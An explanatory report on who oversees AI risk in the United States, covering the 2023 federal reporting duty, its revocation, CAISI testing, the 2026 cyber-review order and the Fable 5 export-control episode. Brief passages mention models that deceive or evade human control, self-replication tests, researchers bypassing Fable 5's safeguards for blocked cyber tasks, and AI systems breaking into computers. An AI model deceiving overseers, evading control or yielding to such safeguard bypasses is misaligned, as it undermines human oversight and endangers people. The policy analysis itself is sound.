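# Who oversees AI risk in the United States: from federal reporting to state and sector regulators

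## What does it mean to oversee AI risk, and who can do it in the United States?

Oversight of AI risk is the work public bodies do to find out what AI systems can do, limit how companies build and use them, and hold someone responsible for the harm they cause. The risks include biased hiring tools, wrong diagnoses, help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and systems that evade human control. No single authority oversees all of these risks in the United States. From October 2023 to January 2025, an executive order required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government. Since then, most binding oversight has come from state laws, regulators of particular industries and state attorneys general. Federal testing of new models is voluntary.

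A developer builds a model, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. A deployer uses a model with customers, patients or staff, as a hospital does when it uses one to summarize patient notes. Many companies are both. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, though the law has no settled name for the category. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that US executive policy used "dual-use foundation models", that the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and that the two terms are not synonyms.

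### Four tools of oversight

The mildest form of oversight is gathering information about a model. A reporting duty legally requires a developer to tell a public body about a model, its tests or an incident. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, distinguish disclosure, which usually gives information to the public, from registration, which gives it to the government before a product reaches the market. Deployers also have information duties, some of them much older than today's AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a bank that refuses a loan must give its reasons, even if it used an algorithm to decide. How useful reports are to officials depends on whether they can evaluate them critically. Guha and colleagues note that fewer than one percent of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022.

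Governments can also set conditions that a company must meet before it acts. A license is the strictest kind. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) models a licensing system on three federal agencies: the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft; the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which controls the development of medicines; and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires a permit to build a reactor and a license to run it. An AI developer could need a license before training a model, before releasing its weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who holds them run the model), or before giving customers access through the developer's servers. No US law requires such a license for frontier models. Milder conditions are more common, such as a duty to write a safety plan and follow it. A legislature might also set conditions for deployers, for example by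 requiring an insurer to assess the effects on patients before it lets software sort their claims.

Inspection means that someone other than the company does the checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors assess safety and security practices at the leading developers. New York City's Local Law 144 instead puts the duty on deployers, making employers that use automated hiring tools responsible for having them audited for bias. Audits are expensive, and an auditor who depends on the company for fees or access may be lenient. Even so, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) favors government-supervised audits, together with incident reports, because they let officials verify companies' claims without a drastic increase in government capacity.

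The last tool is liability, which applies after harm has occurred. A regulator can fine a company, an attorney general can sue it, and an injured person can claim compensation. Who should pay is often unclear. If a hiring system screens out older applicants, the fault may lie in the developer's training data, the employer's settings, or both. Guha and colleagues treat the division of liability between developers and deployers as an open problem. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care beforehand, but a weaker one when the possible harm is so large that no company could cover it.

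### Rules for models and rules for uses

A model-level rule applies because of a model's characteristics, however the model is used, while a use-level rule applies to an activity, such as lending or hiring, regardless of the model involved. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares the two approaches using two state bills, neither of which became law.

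California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was a model-level bill covering models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A later amendment limited it to models that also cost at least $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of such harms. The state attorney general could have sought damages from a developer whose failure caused such harm. The bill therefore combined three of the tools: information, conditions and liability.

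Texas's HB 1709, from 2025, was mainly a use-level bill. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk-management plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system's decisions could materially affect a person's access to services or jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such wording covers far more than its drafters intend. A company that advertises a job on social media relies on an algorithm to choose who sees the ad, so the bill might have required the company to write an impact assessment just to post it.

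Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to use-level rules for frontier AI, and a good one, is that such rules apply too late. If a model learns to deceive people during training, the hospital or bank that later buys access can hardly detect the fault, let alone repair it. But model-level rules also miss some risks. A developer may let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or may combine several weaker models into a dangerous system, without any single model violating the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company, and they offer annual AI research spending above $1 billion as an illustrative trigger. Company-level rules would cover security, staff vetting and internal deployment (a developer's own use of a model before or without releasing it). A spending trigger like this would miss a smaller company that reached the same capabilities while spending less.

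### Training compute as a trigger

Any model-level law has to define which models it covers, and most proposals have used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as distinct from the speed at which computers perform them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 530,000 chips for a week, or about 20,000 for half a year, to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2023 federal order. Chips run below their rated speed in practice, so a developer would need more of them or more time. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25.

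Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, and a cloud company that supplies the chips can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small firms. Heim and Koessler defend the threshold only as a first filter. In their scheme, exceeding the threshold triggers notification and closer study, and tests of the model's capabilities then help determine which safeguards it needs.

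The link between training compute and capability has since loosened. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved through reinforcement learning (training by reward for good answers) and by using more computation on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that a smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold and still outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They also ask whether failed training runs and the compute used to generate artificial training data should count toward a threshold. Two states with the same number in their laws could answer these questions differently.

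A law that relied only on a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some of the systems it was meant to cover. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. The largest models may have used more.

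A fixed compute threshold also covers a growing number of models that are no longer at the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold would cover fewer of these models, but it would also miss more of the new models that need less compute. Compute can still give regulators an early warning, but on this evidence it is a poor test of which models are dangerous when used alone.

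### Who holds the power

Congress has the widest authority. It can pass laws that create a duty, set up and fund an agency to enforce it, and override state law. It has not passed a general law requiring frontier developers to report on the safety of their models.

The president can act faster than Congress, but on a narrower legal basis. The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*. Each order must therefore rest on the president's constitutional powers or on authority that Congress has already delegated. A valid order has the force of law, but it cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and the next president can usually cancel it without Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one policy through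 three such reversals. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union; Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Repealing a statute requires both chambers of Congress to pass a new bill, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override the veto. The next president could cancel Executive Order 14110, the source of the federal reporting duty, without that process.

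Federal agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, and Congress has mostly divided those powers by industry. Sector regulators were dealing with AI before anyone proposed a law for frontier models. Guha and colleagues list, among others, the FDA for medical devices, the Department of Transportation for self-driving cars, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for credit models and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for hiring. These agencies' authority generally applies once there is a product or use in their field, so a general-purpose model that a developer has trained but not yet put to a particular use may fall under none of them.

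Unlike the federal government, states hold what courts call the police power, a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare. A state legislature therefore does not need a specific grant of authority to regulate AI, and it can delegate the job to its own agencies, such as an insurance department. Many states have used this power. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026).

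State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, can sue companies under consumer-protection and other laws, including those that do not mention AI. Injured people can also sue, and in those cases judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents that no reporting duty covers. But it requires a plaintiff with a claim the law recognizes, and it may take years.

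### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Federal law can displace state law, a principle called preemption. It comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes the forms preemption takes.

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law. Field preemption occurs when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer that states may not regulate the field at all, even with rules that agree with the federal ones. Nuclear safety is an example. Conflict preemption occurs when it is impossible to obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The Supreme Court has given the hypothetical example of a federal law that bans the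 sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law that bans those with less than 8%. A grower could not lawfully sell any avocados in that state, so the state law would be preempted.

When federal law preempts state safety rules, people can sometimes still sue under state law. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages under state law for a worker's plutonium contamination, even though federal law preempts state regulation of nuclear safety. Congress had provided no federal remedy for injured people, and the Court doubted that Congress had meant to leave them without any remedy.

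When Congress does legislate, it can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Federal car safety rules, for example, once let carmakers choose among airbags and other automatic restraints. If those rules had been only a floor, a state could have required airbags. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court read them as a ceiling as well, and so blocked a state-law claim that Honda had been negligent in designing a car without a driver's airbag. A federal AI law would raise the same question of whether a state such as California could require more of developers than federal law does.

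### Turning points, October 2023 to November 2026

- **October 30, 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which leads to the federal reporting duty.
- **January 20, 2025:** President Trump revokes the order.
- **September 29, 2025:** California's governor signs SB 53, a safety and reporting law for frontier developers.
- **December 11, 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14365, aimed at limiting state AI laws.
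- **March 2026:** The White House urges Congress to set a uniform national standard, in a framework that a Hoover Institution paper describes.
- **June 4, 2026:** A bipartisan House draft proposes a three-year preemption of state laws, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- **June 2026:** Trump signs an order creating a voluntary framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators.
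- **July 23, 2026:** House sponsors introduce the FRONTIER Act, a bill on AI transparency and evaluation that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites.
- **November 3, 2026:** Democrats make gains in the midterm elections, the "blue wave" of Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*.

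## What did the federal reporting duty require, and how did it end?

The federal reporting duty came from Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days from the order's signing on October 30 to start requiring reports from companies developing powerful AI models and from owners of the computing clusters that could train them.

### What section 4.2 required

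The duty on developers applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks on a wide range of targets, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards to stop users from using the dangerous abilities.

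Since the duty covered planned training as well as finished models, Biden told Commerce to set measurable technical conditions for reporting, and he supplied interim ones. A general model met the interim conditions if its training used more than 10^26 operations. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order does not explain the difference, but specialized biology models are usually much smaller than chatbots, and they are directly relevant to the first of the three listed dangers.

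Individuals and companies that owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The duty covered machines in a single data center, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips at their rated speed. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. The reports gave officials a second way to notice a large training run if its developer did not report it.

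Developers had to report on three subjects:

- **Training:** what they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the process against sophisticated attackers.
- **Model weights:** who owned and held the weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them.
- **Red-team tests:** the results of tests in which people attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

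The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

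The duty covered only tests "that the company has conducted", so a developer that had never tested whether its model could copy itself had no result to report. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run tests, delay releases or fix faults, and it gave officials no power to stop a training run.

Two other parts of section 4.2 concerned foreign customers who train large models on US cloud services. In a letter to the Speaker of the House, printed with the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden said they rested on a separate emergency-powers law, so the dispute over the legal basis of the developers' duty does not affect these parts.

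### A 1950 statute as the source of authority

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for legal authority. Congress passed the act in 1950 to mobilize industry for the Korean War. Its best-known powers let a president require suppliers to fill government orders first and subsidize the production of goods needed for national defense. President Trump used the first power during the COVID-19 pandemic to get ventilators made.

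Section 4.2 relied instead on a less familiar provision, section 705, which lets the president demand reports, records and sworn testimony from "any person" when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Congress specified that this power covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. The president has delegated the power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to survey industries about matters such as employment, supply chains and production.

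Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that Biden stretched the Act beyond its text and history. She accepts that section 705 is broadly worded, but argues that a president may demand information only to administer the Act, which exists to secure the supply of things the country needs for its defense. Earlier presidents used it for minerals, the Trans-Alaska pipeline and vaccines. AI, she argues, is not in short supply, and a report on a model's flaws does not produce more of anything. She suspects that the real purpose was to inform future regulation. She adds that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress handed over a decision of great economic or political significance without clearly saying so. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato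 Institute, complains more broadly that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention.

Commerce explained its reasoning in a notice in the Federal Register (2024). Makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, and frontier models could improve those products. The government therefore needed to know how many US companies were developing such models, in case it had to encourage more. It needed safety results because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the military relied on. It also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities so it could prepare for adversaries who used them.

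Commerce has the stronger argument about the text. The clause on industry studies does not require a shortage, and officials can hardly identify one without asking. Mehra's evidence of an improper purpose is also weak, because the passages she quotes about discrimination, displaced workers and the labeling of AI content all come from the order's opening sections. Section 4.2 itself refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and the Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. On the economic burden, Commerce estimated that regular reporting would take all the new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two or three full-time employees.

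Her objection is stronger against the breadth of the questions. A military that may depend on a model clearly has an interest in who holds the model's weights. Whether the model can replicate itself is less closely related to defense supply, and a permanent series of reports looks more like supervision than a survey. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the point.

### What Commerce collected in 2024

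BIS issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had discussed the plan at a Hoover Institution event, as Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reports. Three days after the survey went out, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had used the Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. BIS later called it a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Companies had to answer the survey, but BIS had not yet set up a regular system.

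The best evidence that companies answered is the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). According to that statement, by late October 2024 developers had told the department about their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. The statement doesn't include company names, the number of replies or any results. In *AI disclosures*, Holmes (2024) requested copies under the Freedom of Information Act, but addressed the request to NIST, although BIS ran the survey. The request's public page lists it as awaiting a response.

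The October statement is not proof that any model had passed 10^26 operations. The duty also covered plans and clusters, so a company could have to report without having trained such a model, and the test results may have come from models below the threshold. In September 2024, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It added that the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", citing an April 2024 tally by the research group Epoch AI.

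More than ten months after Biden signed the order, the agency in charge would not say for certain that even one company was above the threshold. The October statement did not update the estimate. It is not publicly known whether any developer reported a model above 10^26 operations before the duty ended.

### The rule that would have made reports regular

The 2024 survey was a one-time request for information. On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would require companies to report the information every quarter, and invited comments until October 11. The law firm Skadden (2024) described the rule as an amendment to BIS's existing survey regulations, since the bureau already had the authority to request the information.

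Anyone conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months, would have had to report it to BIS by email by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to complete an unfinished answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

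BIS planned to ask about the three subjects in the order and a fourth, which covered any other information on a model's safety and reliability, or on activities or risks that raised national security concerns. The notice attributes all four to section 4.2, but the order lists only three. The fourth was broad enough that BIS could have asked about accidents and near misses, which the order did not mention.

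The proposal also settled some questions the order had left open about what counted. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a developer could not have stayed under the threshold by leaving out the later stages of training. For clusters, BIS raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second but no longer required all the machines to be in one data center, so a cluster spread over several buildings could have counted. BIS left biological models to a separate survey, at the same threshold of 10^23. Universities and research centers could count as "companies."

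Companies' answers would have stayed secret because Section 705 forbids the government to publish information supplied in confidence, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. BIS called the material "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Secrecy would probably have made companies more willing to admit weaknesses, and it would have kept details of dangerous capabilities away from people who might use them. It would also have prevented outside researchers from checking what developers told the government.

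The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, called the rule "a good first step" in its comment but argued that such a snapshot had limited use without more context. Another weakness was that the rule did not require a developer who discovered a serious flaw just after answering BIS's questions to report it before the next quarter.

BIS never put the rule into force. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024. The order that the rule was based on was revoked two months later.

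### The revocation of January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He used an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", which canceled many of his predecessor's measures, as Digital Policy Alert records. That ended the instruction to Commerce to demand reports. Because BIS had not finished its rule, developers had no regulation to obey. A final rule would have remained in effect until Commerce suspended or repealed it.

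Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It refers to Order 14110 as already revoked, so it did not itself end the reporting duty. Trump told the White House advisers for science, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that stood in the way of the new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Where they could not do so immediately, they were to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan for AI. Order 14179 did not create a new reporting duty for developers.

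The government's testing body still operates, now as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce had set it up within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 it began testing new models before release under voluntary agreements with two leading developers, so it did not need section 4.2 to get access. CAISI has since reached similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

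### Could a president revive the duty?

A president could revive the duty under the same Act if the Act is in force. Trump canceled an instruction to use section 705, but only Congress can repeal the section itself.

Congress can also let section 705 expire. Most of the Defense Production Act has an end date, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) does not list section 705 among the exceptions. The Act lapsed from October to November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, and Congress later extended it to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of the next stopgap funding law (2026) contained a further extension, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the law took effect in September. The Act's new end date is probably December 11, 2026, the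 date the draft gives for neighboring programs.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would give the Act a longer renewal, to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The House bill's main new restriction would apply to the power to put government contracts first, which section 4.2 did not use.

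The Trump administration has invoked the Act to increase the production of minerals and energy, and BIS still surveys industry. Newsroom America reported that in November 2026 BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations on the obstacles to 3D printing in defense production.

Even Mehra thinks a narrower duty would be lawful. She would require a president to show a direct connection between the information and national defense capabilities, target specific threats, and tie each demand to a tangible defense need. She expects courts to defer to an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities as a protection against foreign adversaries. Under that test, questions about stolen weights and cyberattacks would be the legally safest, and a general question about a model's reliability would need more justification.

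Commerce has already done much of the drafting and could reuse its 2024 questions and legal reasoning, though it would have to reconsider the threshold of 10^26 operations, which some leading models no longer reach. Commerce took less than three months to send out the first survey. The duty would be more likely to outlast the president who revived it if Commerce also finished the rule this time, but a later administration could still repeal it without congressional approval.

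## What does the federal government now ask of frontier developers?

The federal government asks frontier developers to give it early access to new models, maintain internal safety controls and warn it promptly when something goes wrong. No general federal rule requires them to agree. The requests come through CAISI's testing agreements, an executive order of June 2, 2026, and an accord that President Trump signed with six AI companies that September. However, officials forced one developer to withdraw two models in June 2026, so a company considering refusal also has to weigh the risk of government action.

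### CAISI and its testing agreements

CAISI signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it, dropping the word "safety", and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also wanted it to assess foreign models. The existing agreements remained in place. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own in May 2026, bringing the number of companies to five.

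An agreement with CAISI lets government staff test a developer's model themselves, whereas the old reporting duty covered only developers' own tests. But CAISI has no authority to restrict a model, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) points out, so it can do little with a bad result except pass it on.

CAISI used to publish some of its findings, including a 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June 2026, administration officials told it to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Members of Congress began asking about the pause in August. CAISI had still not resumed publication in early November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*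 (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

The same report describes an office short of money and stable leadership. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days; his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The office also has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although most of the debate about it still uses "CAISI". Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of the president's offices. Some observers hope this will bring the center more influence and money, while critics fear that political staff will soften its findings. Outsiders cannot tell which is happening as long as CAISI publishes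 nothing.

### How Claude Mythos led to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit weaknesses in major operating systems and applications without human help. It did not release the model to the public but, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, shared it with 50 organizations, which used it to find and patch flaws in their own software. When Anthropic planned to add another 70, the White House objected. Officials cited national security and doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve its existing users and the government.

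A model like Mythos is useful to both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. If hospitals and software companies have it a few weeks before everyone else, they can fix flaws that criminals would otherwise find with the same tool. The June order is based on this reasoning, which is why it addresses cyber capability and barely covers other dangers.

Officials first considered something stricter. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that in early May the White House's cyber office was discussing a plan to require the Pentagon to test the safety of models used by federal, state and local governments. Extending compulsory tests to all frontier models would have been legally difficult because the executive branch lacks clear authority to vet models before release, as Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, explained in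 an interview with Lawfare. Ball had helped devise a voluntary alternative that would use CAISI.

Trump was due to sign an order setting up a voluntary system on May 21 but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other selected partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and companies also feared that the system would become compulsory.

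The president signed a revised version in private twelve days later. It cut the 90 days to 30 and called for consulting the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees NIST, instead of going directly to NIST's director. BGR found no other notable differences. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

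### What the June order provides

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review process. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role.

The agencies first had to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The order doesn't mention training compute, so a model trained with far fewer operations than the 2023 threshold of 10^26 can qualify if it is good enough at hacking. That is an improvement, but developers can't work out for themselves whether a model passes a classified benchmark,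 as they could with the compute threshold. The second step therefore lets a developer ask the government whether a model it is still building counts.

If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Under the order, the period ends when the first outside partners get the model, though press reports often describe it as 30 days before public release, which may come later. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered two days would meet the terms of the order, though perhaps not those of the unpublished framework that implements it. The access comes with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property.

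Finally, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order also directs CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It sets up a voluntary clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and agencies can check newly found software flaws and coordinate patches. The order does not specify what officials should do if their tests show that a model is too dangerous to release.

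The last clause states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because officials cannot treat the section as the source of such a power but keep any power they hold under another law. The order's general provisions expressly preserve those powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

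### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On June 12, BIS, the Commerce bureau that had run the 2024 survey, ordered Anthropic under export controls to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

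According to the Atlantic Council, the order stemmed from reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Commerce lifted the controls after 19 days. According to Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organizations.

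OpenAI then introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26. It had shared the partners' names with the government and said that officials had asked it to limit access. It launched the model broadly on July 9, after the administration approved the release. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not want such arrangements to become "the long-term default".

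Critics from different political camps have called the result a de facto licensing system. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI could hardly treat a request as voluntary two weeks after the government had shut off its competitor's product. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the technology industry, reached the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview.

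They are right about those few weeks, but a real licensing system would publish its conditions, let companies appeal a refusal, and cover every developer. The administration's version did none of this, so it was more arbitrary than a license for the two companies it affected and did not bind the others. It is also unclear whether the approvals continued in that form. Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model in July, apparently without a dispute.

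### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" of August 1 (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, staff went over it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Only participants were to see the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

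The framework exists, but nobody outside the process can say what it contains, and there is no public list of the companies that joined. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists six companies with access to the details: the five above and Google. Those companies have not necessarily joined, because a company can attend a meeting or read the rules without promising to submit its next model.

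The administration has held to this position. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's cyber office then declined to produce the key documents, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information).

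There are good reasons to keep the cyber tests secret, because attackers could use a published test to learn what to practice, and developers could train their models for it. These reasons do not apply to the list of participants or to the grounds on which officials may ask for a delay.

The question about foreign governments is somewhat urgent for Britain, whose AI Security Institute has long tested American models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not give the institute their new models. If the companies did restrict access, they did not end it entirely, since the institute's December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, describes tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

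### The September accord and the task force

On September 29, after a summer of reports about AI systems breaking into other companies' computers, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the president calls "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has described the accord as "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. The AP noted in November that his administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

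The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in early October, is responsible for carrying out the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Congress has given the task force no authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

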